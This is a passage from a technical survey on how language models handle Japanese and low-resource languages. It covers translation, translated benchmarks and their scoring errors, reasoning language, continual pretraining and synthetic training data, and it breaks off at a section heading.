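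Writing freely in such a language can be easier for a model than translating into it, because the model can choose a topic and avoid unfamiliar words. To make parallel text, Zebaze and colleagues therefore had Gemma 3 27B write paragraphs in each of their ten languages and NLLB-200 translate the sentences into English. They then trained Llama 3 8B on the resulting pairs, about a million in all, to translate from English into those languages. Before this training, Llama scored 12.3 BLEU from English into Hausa with five similar examples in the prompt. Afterwards it scored 19.7, slightly above Gemma's 19.0. Some of the improvement must have come from NLLB-200, which supplied the English half of every pair.

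A model can also fail to read a language if the script is rare. People in Mongolia mostly write Mongolian in Cyrillic. The vertical Traditional script has far less digital text, and many of its letters can stand for more than one sound. In *CoPiT*, Bayarsaikhan, Kim and Chang (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on translating Traditional-script text into English. Translating directly, it scored 2.8 on a version of BLEU that counts sequences of up to three words. It scored 14.1 when it first worked out the sounds and converted the text to Cyrillic, so it evidently had some ability in Mongolian that it could not use when translating directly from the Traditional script.

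### Japanese and English

In WMT25, language models translated from English into Japanese well, but not as well as professional translators. The human translation scored 89.2 and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 85.8, a statistically significant difference. Gemini scored higher than the human translation for Czech, Russian and several other languages.

The 40 raters for Japanese did not agree closely. The correlation between their scores on the same passages was 0.28, compared with 0.69 for Icelandic. This may be partly because the Japanese translations were good. Raters marked an average of 1.2 errors per passage, and when most translations are good, small differences in taste have more effect on the ranking.

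WMT25 tested translation from Japanese only into Chinese, not into English. Raters marked errors, and each one lowered the score, so a translation without errors scored 0. The human translation came first at −3.5, followed by Gemini at −4.4, Claude 4 at −5.9 and GPT-4.1 at −6.2. Mistral Medium did worse, at −10.0, although it had scored 84.8 from English into Japanese. It also did comparatively badly from English into Chinese, so its weakness is more likely in Chinese than in Japanese.

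*JP-TL-Bench* (2026) tests translation between Japanese and English in both directions, using a language model as the judge. Its developers, who were building bilingual models, found that existing tests could not show which of two good translations was better, so their judge compares translations in pairs. A statistical model converts each system's wins and losses against a fixed set of other systems into a score from 0 to 10. These scores can rank systems consistently, but they cannot show whether Japanese readers would agree with the ranking.

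Translating into English often means adding information that the Japanese leaves out. Consider these two sentences:

昨日、先生に会いました。お元気そうでした。
*Kinō, sensei ni aimashita. O-genki-sō deshita.*

Word for word, this is "Yesterday, professor *ni* met. Well-looking was." Neither Japanese sentence has a subject. A natural translation is "I met the professor yesterday. She looked well." The table shows how a translator could arrive at each part.

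| English needs | What the Japanese provides |
|---|---|
| Who met the professor | Nothing explicit. In a statement like this, it is usually the speaker. |
| Who looked well | The respectful prefix お (*o-*) rules out the speaker, and the professor is the person just mentioned. |
| "He" or "she" | Nothing in either sentence. |

The ending そう (*sō*, "looks") also suggests another person, as in the earlier sentence about the mother who looks cold. The translator has to look elsewhere in the document to choose the pronoun, or avoid the choice by writing "The professor looked well".

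A system that translates one sentence at a time receives only お元気そうでした. It could reasonably write "You looked well", which would be right in a letter to the professor. The original context makes the meaning clear, so the mistake comes from how the system divides the text. A model that reads the whole document can avoid it.

In the opposite direction, English leaves out the relationship between the speakers. "I'll send it tomorrow" could be any of these:

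- 明日送るね (*Ashita okuru ne*), to a friend.
- 明日送ります (*Ashita okurimasu*), to a colleague.
- 明日お送りいたします (*Asu o-okuri itashimasu*), to a customer.

All three also drop "I" and "it". A translator who uses the first in a business email conveys the facts correctly but in badly the wrong tone. A user of a general model can prevent this by adding that the message is for a customer, but NLLB-200 can't take such an instruction. Automatic scores handle such cases poorly. If the reference translation uses the second form, chrF gives the third a lower score even when the third suits the situation better.

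### Translating from a grammar book

Thousands of languages have almost no text online, but linguists have written detailed grammars of many of them. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether a model could use such a grammar to learn to translate Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. They gave the models passages from the grammar, entries from a word list and example sentences with translations. They then compared the models' translations with those of a person who had learned from the same materials.

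| Direction | Best model, chrF | Person, chrF | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalamang into English | 44.7 | 51.6 | 6.9 |
| English into Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 | 11.2 |

The model's two scores are almost equal, but they measure text in different languages. The model was further behind the person when it had to write Kalamang.

A grammar book contains both explanations and translated example sentences. Seth Aycock and colleagues tested the two separately in a follow-up study and found that nearly all the improvement came from the example sentences, so for translation the book served mainly as a small collection of parallel text.

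Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, used the explanations to make more example sentences. They worked with Kalamang, with Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect in Switzerland, and with Mandan, a critically endangered language of North Dakota. From each grammar they extracted 761 to 981 translated sentences and 144 to 519 rules. They also took word lists from the Kalamang and Tuatschin grammars, and used a separate dictionary for Mandan.

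Gemini 2.5 Flash then replaced one word in an example sentence and applied the rules that the new word required. Given "The cat drank milk" and a word list, it might write "The dog drank milk" and adjust any endings. The researchers varied the part of speech they replaced, the number of new sentences, and whether Gemini received short rules or whole sections of the book. This produced 32 training sets for each language, each with about 1,900 to 7,660 sentence pairs. They trained a separate copy of Gemini on each set and tested it on translation into English. The table gives the chrF++ scores.

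| Method | Kalamang | Tuatschin | Mandan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini without help | 11.3 | 22.3 | 10.5 |
| Rules in the prompt | 25.3 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| Sections of the book in the prompt | 27.8 | 23.5 | 11.2 |
| Training on the book's own sentences | 12.7 | 26.4 | 13.1 |
| Training on new sentences, average of 32 sets | 14.7 | 25.4 | 10.4 |
| Training on new sentences, best of 32 sets | 21.5 | 31.7 | 16.4 |

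For Kalamang, putting the book in the prompt worked better than any of the training sets. Short rules alone more than doubled the Kalamang score but slightly lowered the scores in the other two languages. The Kalamang gain seems to conflict with Aycock and colleagues' result. The format may matter, since Ravikumar and colleagues cite other work in which rules helped once people had rewritten them in a structured form.

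Training on the new sentences helped less than the last row suggests. The researchers picked the best attempts by their test scores, and with 32 attempts, some will score well by luck. On average, the new sentences beat the book's own sentences only in Kalamang. In Mandan, just 16% of the training sets beat the book's sentences. A single Mandan word can express what takes a whole sentence in English, so it is difficult to replace a word correctly. The dictionary also supplied only 459 entries.

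All these scores are low. Gemini got about 11 in Kalamang and Mandan without help, and much of that probably comes from letter sequences that any two English sentences share. It got 22 in Tuatschin without help, probably because it had seen related Romansh text. The study tested only translation into English, so its scores do not show whether a model trained this way could write any of the three languages.

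## Reasoning and factual questions asked in different languages

A maths problem has the same answer in every language. If a model solves it in English but not in Japanese, the model may be worse at reading Japanese or reasoning from it, or there may be an error in the translation or the scoring program. The best models of 2026 answer general knowledge questions almost as well in Japanese, Swahili and Yoruba as in English. Smaller models still do much worse in some languages, and their weakest languages are not always those with the least training text.

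### Tests that ask the same questions in many languages

The table describes three widely used tests. All of them consist of English questions and their translations.

| Test | Languages | Questions per language | Type of question | Translators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 11 | 250 | School maths problems | Professionals |
| Global-MMLU | 42 | About 14,000 | Four-option questions in 57 subjects | Professionals, volunteers and Google Translate |
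| MMLU-ProX | 29 | 11,829 | Harder questions with ten options | A language model, with human checks |

Freda Shi and colleagues created MGSM in 2022 from GSM8K, an English collection of math problems. A typical problem takes several steps of arithmetic, and the model gets credit only for the right final number.

Global-MMLU extends MMLU, an English test of subjects such as law and medicine, to other languages. Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) object in *MMLU-ProX* that Global-MMLU's mixture of translators makes its quality uneven, so a low score may come from a bad translation. For their own test, they had Claude Sonnet 3.7 translate each question, then criticise and revise its translation. An OpenAI model then flagged serious errors for people to fix. In 15 languages, two professional translators also rated a sample of 280 questions. Their ratings for translation accuracy averaged 4.60 out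 of 5 in Japanese and 4.06 in Yoruba, so the Yoruba questions are probably somewhat less reliable.

AfroBench covers more tasks but only African languages. Shikwambane (2026) describes it in *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* as 22 datasets for 15 tasks in 64 languages. Models did far better in English than in the African languages, and they scored higher in languages with more digital text. Small models built for one task sometimes beat large general ones.

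### How far the gap has narrowed

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives Global-MMLU results for its current models as a percentage of each model's own English score. The table includes two current models alongside older ones.

| Language | Claude Sonnet 3.5 (2024) | Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) | Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 96.9% | 98.0% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
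| Japanese | 92.7% | 96.2% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Hindi | 89.3% | 96.7% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 85.9% | 95.2% | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 83.9% | 89.5% | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 64.9% | 78.9% | 87.0% | 98.5% |

The gap narrowed most in Yoruba, from 35% to 1.5%. The older and newer results are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic tested the older models on a different translation of MMLU, made entirely by professionals. But the change of translation is unlikely to explain a gain this large. Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the current models, still scores 13% lower in Yoruba than in English.

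This progress is recent. In 2023, GPT-4 scored only 5.6 points lower in Japanese than in English on machine-translated MMLU questions, but it did far worse in several African languages. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives GPT-4's scores on a translated version of ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science. The model scored 89.7% in English and 83.5% in Swahili, but only 31.7% in Yoruba, 28.8% in Hausa and 27.4% in Amharic. Most of the questions have four options, so the last three scores are little better than guessing. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored between 65% and 76% in the same three languages.

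Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 compares models from three developers on Global-MMLU. Japanese is one of the 15 languages in the high-resource average.

| Language | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9% | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| High-resource average | 91.6% | 93.1% | 91.5% |
| Mid-resource average | 91.4% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Swahili | 89.2% | 91.3% | 89.2% |
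| Kyrgyz | 88.9% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
| Yoruba | 84.4% | 88.4% | 83.8% |
| Igbo | 82.9% | 89.3% | 86.4% |

The averages for high- and mid-resource languages are almost identical, so a moderate amount of text seems to be enough for these models. The hardest language is Igbo for Claude, Yoruba for GPT and Kyrgyz for Gemini, which suggests that each developer's choice of training data matters as well as the amount of text available.

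High scores can make the remaining gaps between languages look smaller than users would find them. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 7.1% of the English questions and 17.1% of the Igbo questions wrongly, which is 2.4 times as many mistakes in Igbo. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports only the average across all 42 languages, 94.0%, which hides any such differences. Anthropic also cautions that multiple-choice tests may not capture fluency, grammar or cultural awareness.

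Harder questions produced wider gaps in 2025. The table shows MMLU-ProX scores for four of the 36 models that Xuan and colleagues tested.

| Language | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 3 235B, reasoning | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.8% | 79.5% | 80.7% | 66.5% |
| Afrikaans | 77.2% | 80.9% | 80.6% | 62.0% |
| Japanese | 75.6% | 76.9% | 77.1% | 59.3% |
| Swahili | 71.9% | 75.0% | 70.8% | 52.8% |
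| Yoruba | 53.4% | 57.0% | 49.3% | 32.4% |
| Wolof | 43.2% | 58.6% | 36.9% | 8.8% |

Guessing would score about 10%, so Gemma's score shows almost no ability to answer these questions in Wolof. Larger models improved accuracy most in languages with low scores. The Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters scored 12.6 points higher than the one with 4 billion in English, and 20.5 points higher in Wolof.

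### Why Japanese can score below Swahili

All four models scored higher in Afrikaans than in Japanese, although Afrikaans has far less text. Afrikaans is closely related to Dutch and fairly close to English, so transfer from those languages is a likely explanation.

Swahili has no such advantage, yet models sometimes score higher in Swahili than in Japanese too. Takase and Honda tested four models on MGSM, with six solved examples before each problem and the reasoning in the same language as the question.

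| Model | English | French | Japanese | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 87.2% | 64.4% | 76.0% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 95.6% | 82.4% | 77.6% | 83.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.8% | 64.0% | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0% | 80.4% | 75.6% | 84.8% | 84.4% |

The amount of text in each language does not by itself determine how the languages rank. Gemma scored 8.8 points higher in Swahili than in Japanese, although Japanese's share of Common Crawl is more than 50 times as large. Three of the four models did better in Bengali than in French, although French has more text.

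Part of the explanation is that some of the translated problems were wrong. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, a Google study, examined MGSM after noticing that strong models did surprisingly badly in French. They found errors that change the answer:

- One English problem asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts. The German version asks how many are.
- Another says that an orange costs 5 less than a watermelon. In German it costs "5 times less".
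- In a third, every second glass is cheaper. In German, every additional glass is.

The English originals also had faults. One problem's expected answer did not follow from its numbers, and another did not specify whether to give the length of a job in minutes or seconds. Peter and colleagues changed 22 of the 250 English problems.

The scoring program caused other errors. It read a full stop as a decimal point, so a correct French answer of 2.000, meaning two thousand, counted as 2. It also couldn't match Bengali digits with the expected answers. Gemma 3 27B, which often wrote its answers in these digits, scored 45.2% in Bengali with this program and 86.4% on the same problems with a better one.

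Peter and colleagues corrected the problems and the scoring, then retested 11 models. The table shows three of the models' scores before and after the corrections.

| Model | English | French | Japanese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 99.6 | 80.0 → 98.4 | 91.2 → 100 | 95.2 → 98.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.4 → 100 | 86.8 → 98.0 | 85.6 → 93.2 | 86.4 → 91.6 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 97.6 → 99.6 | 84.4 → 97.6 | 86.8 → 95.2 | 75.6 → 81.2 |

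Eight of the 11 models scored lower in Japanese than in Swahili before the corrections, but all 11 scored higher in Japanese afterwards. Improving the scoring method made almost no difference to the Japanese results, so nearly all the gain came from correcting the test problems.

The corrections alone do not explain the 8.8-point gap between Gemma's Japanese and Swahili scores in Takase and Honda's result, because they raised the Japanese score by only 2.4 points more than the Swahili score. Gemma's apparent weakness in Japanese seems to come largely from how it was tested. On the uncorrected problems, it scored 85.6% in Japanese with Peter and colleagues' prompt, which had no solved examples, and 75.6% with Takase and Honda's. Its Swahili scores with the two prompts differed by only 2 points.

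The corrected test has its own bias, because Peter and colleagues looked for faults in problems that most strong models got wrong and revised them until models could solve them. These revisions are part of the reason strong models score close to 100% in every language. The test is better evidence about weaker models, and some of their gaps between languages remained. GPT OSS 20B still scored 18 points lower in Swahili than in English, and Gemma 3 12B scored 10 points lower in Japanese.

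Even after the corrections, the languages' ranking does not simply follow the amount of training text in each. Both Gemma models scored slightly higher in Thai and Telugu than in Japanese, though by only a few problems out of 250.

Similar faults probably affect other translated tests. *PluraMath* (2026), a maths test for less-covered languages, reports translation errors and wrong English answers in PolyMath, an earlier multilingual test. The machine translations made for *PluraMath* also needed many corrections, to fix errors such as damaged formulas and mathematical terms borrowed from a related language.

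### English inside the model

A model may also use English internally when the question and the answer are both in another language. It processes text in layers, each of which passes lists of numbers to the next. Normally the model converts only the last layer's numbers into token probabilities, but researchers can apply the same conversion to an earlier layer to see which tokens are most probable there.

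In 2024, Chengzhi Zhong and colleagues used this method on models working in Japanese. The middle layers of Llama 2, which had very little Japanese in its training text, favoured English tokens. When completing the sentence about the cat, a model like Llama 2 might favour "milk" in its middle layers and 牛乳 only near the end. Xuan and colleagues call this pattern the "English pivot". Two models trained on much more Japanese, Swallow and one from the LLM-jp project, favoured a mixture of English and Japanese in their middle layers.

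This doesn't prove that the model translates the sentence into English and back, because the middle layers may represent an idea that both languages share. In a model trained mostly on English, the token closest to that idea will often be an English one.

### Reasoning in English or in the user's language

The language of a model's written reasoning is easier to observe and change. Takase and Honda repeated their MGSM test with solved examples that kept each question in its original language but gave the working in English, Chinese or Japanese. The first three score columns show averages across questions in all 11 languages.

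| Model | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese | Reasoning in Japanese | Japanese questions, reasoning in English | Japanese questions, reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.2% | 54.9% | 50.8% | 58.8% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.1% | 84.8% | 83.0% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 84.5% | 87.2% | 77.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 74.8% | 78.1% | 68.8% | 71.2% | 76.0% |
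| LLM-jp 3.1 13B | 43.7% | 38.6% | 49.2% | 64.0% | 66.0% |

For the first three models, reasoning in English raised the score on Japanese questions by 5 to 10 points. Many of their errors on these questions evidently came from reasoning in Japanese rather than from misreading the question. Reasoning in English also reduced the gap between Gemma's Swahili score and its lower Japanese score from 8.8 points to 2.4, or six problems.

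Some models did best in a language other than English. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best on average in Chinese, and LLM-jp did best in Japanese. Even on English questions, LLM-jp scored 77.6% when it reasoned in Japanese and 57.2% when it reasoned in English.

Takase and Honda conclude that models reason well in languages that are frequent in their pretraining text, but this is only part of the explanation. They estimate that English made up most of the training text of both LLM-jp and Qwen 2.5, yet neither model did best in English. Post-training may explain the difference, since models usually learn to write out their reasoning at that stage, but the experiment did not test this.

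Longer reasoning can also help in smaller languages. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3 on the English questions in MMLU-ProX, but 11.3 points higher in Wolof and 9.3 points higher in Yoruba. However, turning on Qwen 3 32B's reasoning mode lowered its Yoruba score from 25.7% to 18.8%, even though it raised its Zulu score from 17.9% to 35.2%.

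### General ability and knowledge of Japan

If reasoning carries over from English, a model could get better at maths in Japanese without training on more Japanese text. Knowledge of Japan is less likely to carry over, because much of it appears only in Japanese. Takase and Honda looked for this difference by comparing models' scores with the compute used to train them. They measured compute as parameters multiplied by training tokens, first for all the text and then for the Japanese text alone.

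The tests fell into two groups. The first covered maths and general subjects, using the Japanese versions of MGSM and MMLU-ProX. The second covered Japanese culture, using two sets of open questions, NIILC and JAQKET, and the relevant part of JMMLU, a multiple-choice test.

Average scores on the maths and general questions rose linearly with the logarithm of total training compute (R² = 0.60). Average scores on the cultural questions rose linearly with the logarithm of the compute used on Japanese text (R² = 0.57). Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about the same number of points, so going from 1 to 10 units of Japanese training would help cultural scores about as much as going from 10 to 100.

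Two of the models illustrate the difference. Qwen 2.5 is a large Chinese model with little Japanese in its training text, and Sarashina2.2 is a small model from Japan. Takase and Honda estimated the token counts.

| | Qwen 2.5 32B | Sarashina2.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens in all languages | 18 trillion | 11 trillion |
| Training tokens in Japanese | 0.14 trillion | 2.3 trillion |
| Total cost, relative to Sarashina | 17 | 1 |
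| Cost of Japanese text, relative to Sarashina | 0.66 | 1 |
| MGSM in Japanese | 76.0% | 60.4% |
| MMLU-ProX in Japanese | 61.2% | 30.2% |
| Japanese culture, NIILC | 26.8% | 52.0% |
| Japanese culture, JAQKET | 49.9% | 68.2% |
| Japanese culture, JMMLU | 84.3% | 81.9% |

Qwen did much better on the maths and general questions. Sarashina did much better on both sets of open questions about Japan, despite having less than a tenth as many parameters as Qwen. Qwen was slightly ahead on the multiple-choice questions about Japan. A large model may be able to rule out wrong options without knowing the answer, which would make multiple-choice tests less sensitive to missing knowledge.

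The regressions leave about 40% of the variation in scores unexplained. Different organisations developed the models independently, with different text and post-training, so the models differed in much more than training compute. None had more than 32 billion parameters, and the fitted relationships may not hold for the much larger models in commercial chatbots. The figures for compute used on Japanese text are also uncertain because they depend on estimates of each language's share of the training text. Takase and Honda expect the pattern to hold in other languages, but they tested only Japanese.

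The distinction still suggests caution about the small gaps on Global-MMLU. Its questions come from an English test that includes subjects such as US history and US law, so a model could score almost as well in Japanese as in English and still know little about Japan.

Some newer tests use local material instead. INCLUDE, for example, takes its questions from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages. Anthropic reports average scores of 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 90.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the best models also answer most of these local questions correctly. But the averages don't show which languages the models do worst in, and they can't be compared directly with Global-MMLU scores because the questions are different.

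### Facts that a model knows in only one language

A model may answer a factual question correctly in English and wrongly in another language. One plausible reason is that it has not learned that a name in one language and its equivalent in the other refer to the same thing. For example, "Hemingway" and ヘミングウェイ (*Heminguwei*) have no characters in common, so a model that learned about the writer from English text also has to learn that the Japanese name refers to him.

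Researchers usually measure consistency across languages by taking the questions a model gets right in English and counting how many it also gets right in the other language. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) does this with true and false claims, such as statements about a country's official language. If a model judges 80 out of 100 claims correctly in English, and 60 of those 80 correctly in Japanese, its consistency is 75%. Counting how often the answers agree would be misleading, because a model that made the same mistakes in both languages would score well.

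Such a measure cannot show how a model learned a fact. If a model correctly states in Persian when someone was born, it may have learned the date from Persian text or from English text. To separate the two, *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) trained a model further on Persian text, after removing any text that mentioned the people, places or other subjects of the test questions. Any facts about them that the model could then recall in Persian had to come from English.

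The model scored 39.9% on the measure of transfer, compared with a floor of 26.0% for a model with no relevant knowledge. If the floor represents lucky guesses, only about a fifth of the facts carried over (13.9 points out of a possible 74). A small amount of real transfer probably took place, because the English model showed no advantage on these facts before its Persian training, as it would have if they were just easier to guess.

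This fits the earlier finding that models do not easily transfer medical facts between English and Japanese. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, tested models on statements that mix two languages and found that consistency varied with language family and script. They traced part of the inconsistency to a bottleneck at one layer. The most promising remedies were training on text that switches between languages and training that explicitly matches words with their translations. Both give the model direct evidence that two names refer to the same thing, which separate documents in English and Japanese rarely provide.

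## Adding text in a language: further training, translated text and synthetic text

Facts a model learns in English do not carry over easily to Japanese, so the obvious remedy is to train it on more Japanese text. Instead of building a new model, a developer can further pretrain an existing one on text in the chosen language, which is called continual pretraining. If the language has too little text, developers also add text translated from English, new text written by a model, or English text itself.

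### How continual pretraining works

Continual pretraining is like ordinary pretraining, but it starts from the parameters of a finished model instead of random numbers. The model therefore starts with the English, arithmetic and any Japanese it has already learned. Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) describes a recent use of this method to adapt OpenAI's open models GPT OSS 20B and 120B.

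A base model is usually a better starting point than a post-trained one, because further training on plain text can undo some of the effects of post-training. OpenAI released GPT OSS only in post-trained form, so the Swallow team had to start from that version.

The developer then decides whether to change the vocabulary. If the tokenizer splits 犬 ("dog") into three bytes, the developer can add a token for the whole character. The model has no list of numbers for the new token, so developers commonly start with the average of the lists for the three bytes and let training improve it. Japanese sentences then take fewer tokens, but the model has to relearn how to use a word it could already process in pieces. Many newer tokenizers handle Japanese fairly well, so developers have less reason to change them than they did with Llama 2.

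Developers must also choose the mix of text. Training only on Japanese could weaken the model's other abilities, because they all depend on the same parameters and Japanese web pages give the model little practice in skills such as programming. Developers reduce this risk by including text similar to what the model was originally trained on. The Swallow team used 400 billion tokens, nearly half of them from a newer version of the Japanese web corpus that Okazaki and colleagues built. The rest included English web pages, parallel text, mathematics, code, and model-written questions and answers based on Japanese pages. The team also added examples of reasoning written by GPT OSS, to preserve the model's own way of working through problems.

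Finally, the developer post-trains the model. The Swallow team used examples of good replies and then reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

The finished 20B and 120B models scored 13.0 and 11.4 points higher, respectively, than the originals on JamC-QA, a test of knowledge about Japan. The 120B model also gained 15 points on an American mathematics competition but lost 8.6 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions in English. The team has not found the cause of the loss. These comparisons measure the effect of the whole training process, so the mathematics gain may come more from reinforcement learning than from the added text.

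### Four Japanese models before and after

Takase and Honda compared four models adapted to Japanese with the original models. The table gives the percentage scores before and after adaptation. The Swallow model here is an earlier one from the same project, based on Llama 3.1 8B. The other three are based on Qwen 2.5 32B.

| Test | Swallow | ABEJA | ELYZA | Bakeneko |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths in Japanese (MGSM) | 53.2 → 60.0 | 76.0 → 32.8 | 76.0 → 69.2 | 82.4 → 84.0 |
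| Maths in English (MGSM) | 78.8 → 76.8 | 87.2 → 90.8 | 87.2 → 61.6 | 92.0 → 94.4 |
| General questions in Japanese (MMLU-ProX) | 28.7 → 36.2 | 61.2 → 58.1 | 61.2 → 62.9 | 51.0 → 64.9 |
| Japanese culture (NIILC) | 30.7 → 58.3 | 26.8 → 42.5 | 26.8 → 36.2 | 35.4 → 32.3 |
| Japanese culture (JAQKET) | 27.5 → 65.5 | 49.9 → 70.5 | 49.9 → 61.7 | 48.4 → 51.2 |

Swallow improved on every Japanese test and lost at most 2 points in English maths. It gained 28 and 38 points on the two sets of questions about Japan but only 7 in Japanese maths. This fits the earlier finding that knowledge of Japan depends on Japanese text, while maths depends more on training in general. On the questions about Japan, Swallow scored close to models trained from scratch with much more Japanese, such as LLM-jp-3.1 13B, which scored 51.2% on NIILC and 69.4% on JAQKET.

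ABEJA's version shows that continual pretraining can sharply lower a model's score on some tasks. Its JAQKET score rose by more than 20 points, but its score in Japanese maths fell by 43. The model probably had not forgotten its maths or its Japanese, since its English score rose and its score on general questions in Japanese fell by only 3 points. It may have become worse at reasoning in Japanese, or it may have started writing answers in a form that the scoring program could not read, as Gemma did with Bengali digits, but the scores alone cannot show which.

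Bakeneko's 14-point gain on general questions probably came mostly from post-training rather than Japanese text, because the finished model was post-trained and the base model it started from was not. Alibaba's own post-trained Qwen 2.5 32B scored 61.2% on the same questions, so post-training accounts for most of the gain. Bakeneko's knowledge of Japan hardly changed.

All four developers post-trained their models after adding text, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the added text. The comparisons still show that developers should test both old and new abilities in both languages.

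### Whether it saves computation

Earlier studies reported that continual pretraining produces a good model in a new language with much less computation than training from scratch. Takase and Honda disagree. They found that a given amount of computation spent on Japanese text raised scores on Japanese culture by about the same amount in adapted models as in models trained from scratch.

Adapting an existing model still takes a developer less computation than training an equally capable one from scratch. Adding 100 billion tokens to Qwen 2.5 would take about 0.6% of the computation that Alibaba used for the original 18 trillion. A new model of the same size trained on only those 100 billion tokens might match the adapted model's knowledge of Japan, but it would be far worse at maths because it would lack Alibaba's original training.

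Longpre and colleagues found that the better starting point depends on how much training the developer can do. They trained models with 2 billion parameters on one language at a time, starting either from scratch or from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model already trained on many languages. In all eight languages tested, the models that started from the checkpoint had a lower loss at first, but the models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

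Longpre and colleagues do not explain the crossover. One possibility is that a model already fitted to hundreds of languages cannot easily adapt its parameters to a single language. The crossover would come at a different point if the checkpoint had trained for longer or on a different mixture. Larger models reach the crossover later. If their fitted trend holds, a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 2.5 times as many tokens to reach it, or roughly 350 to 700 billion.

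The two studies seem to conflict for smaller amounts of text, but they measured different things.

| | Takase and Honda | Longpre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Answers to questions about Japan | Loss in the target language |
| Training counted | All Japanese training, including the starting model's | Only training after the starting point |
| Models | Finished models from several developers | Models trained for the experiment |
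| Advantage of starting from an existing model | None per unit of Japanese training | Yes, up to 144 to 283 billion tokens |

Both results can be true. A multilingual checkpoint starts with a lower loss because it has already learned some of the target language and because training on related languages helps it predict ordinary words and grammar. That earlier training helps much less with questions about a Japanese festival or television programme. Takase and Honda also count the Japanese text used to train the starting model, which removes part of that model's advantage. Their line also fits the data loosely enough that it could hide a modest advantage.

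Most languages have too little text for a developer to reach the point where training from scratch works better than starting from an existing model. Japanese has enough web text for a developer to pass that point without repeating any. For Hindi, a developer would have to go through all the Hindi text in MADLAD-400 between 18 and 36 times to reach it. Starting from an existing model is therefore the sensible choice for most lower-resource languages.

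### Having a model write more Japanese

A developer with a small corpus can ask a language model to rewrite it. Kiyomaru, Oda and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models with Synthetic Data*, tested this by pretending that Japanese had much less text than it does. They trained every model on 72 billion tokens, of which only 9 billion were original Japanese web text. They filled the other 63 billion in six ways:

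- repeating the original text seven more times;
- adding English web text;
- translating that English text into Japanese;
- paraphrasing the original text in four styles, from language for a toddler to terse, difficult prose;
- adding questions and answers about each original page;
- adding 63 billion tokens of other real Japanese web text, for comparison.

Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B wrote all the synthetic text. The table gives average scores out of 100 on reading comprehension, two sets of open questions and translation into Japanese. For the last column, the researchers trained the largest models further on examples of these tasks.

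| Source of the other 63 billion tokens | 1.8B model | 3.8B model | 7.2B model | 7.2B model after task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated Japanese | 41.0 | 34.0 | 36.6 | 63.9 |
| English | 34.7 | 43.4 | 44.2 | 64.4 |
| Translated English | 41.1 | 44.7 | 49.1 | 67.0 |
| Paraphrases | 50.1 | 51.1 | 58.4 | 69.3 |
| Questions and answers | 45.3 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 69.4 |
| More real Japanese | 46.2 | 49.7 | 52.0 | 69.7 |

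Before task training, models trained on paraphrases scored higher at every size than models trained on additional real Japanese text. Some of this advantage came from the format, because both the paraphrases and the question-and-answer text contain many questions with answers, which give a model practice for the tests. Task training gives every model that practice, and it cut the lead of paraphrasing over repetition from 22 points to 5 in the largest model. After task training, real Japanese text gave slightly higher scores than synthetic text. The difference was clearer in the 3.8B model, which scored 68.9 with real Japanese and 66.1 with the best synthetic text.

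Translated English text did little to improve the models' knowledge of Japan. A page about American tax law, for example, contains nothing about Japan even when translated into Japanese. After task training, models trained on translations scored lower on NIILC than models trained on repeated Japanese text, at all three sizes. The largest models scored 40.4 with translation, 41.4 with repetition and 50.6 with paraphrases.

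The experiment only partly reproduces the conditions of a language with little text, because Qwen 3 had almost certainly trained on far more than 9 billion tokens of Japanese and could add information from that training to the paraphrases. This may be why 9 billion tokens of original text matched 72 billion. Kiyomaru and colleagues acknowledge that many languages have no model fluent enough to do the rewriting. They also warn that a new model can inherit the biases and mistakes of the model that wrote its training text, and that these can grow if developers use the new model to write more text.

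Synthetic text also takes a lot of computing to produce. Generating the three synthetic corpora took a machine with eight high-end graphics processors about 80 days, while training the largest model took 12. A developer can avoid much of this computing by generating less text and reusing it. With the smallest model, 9 billion tokens of synthetic text used four times worked about as well as 63 billion used once, except that repeated paraphrases did slightly worse.

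### Translating English text

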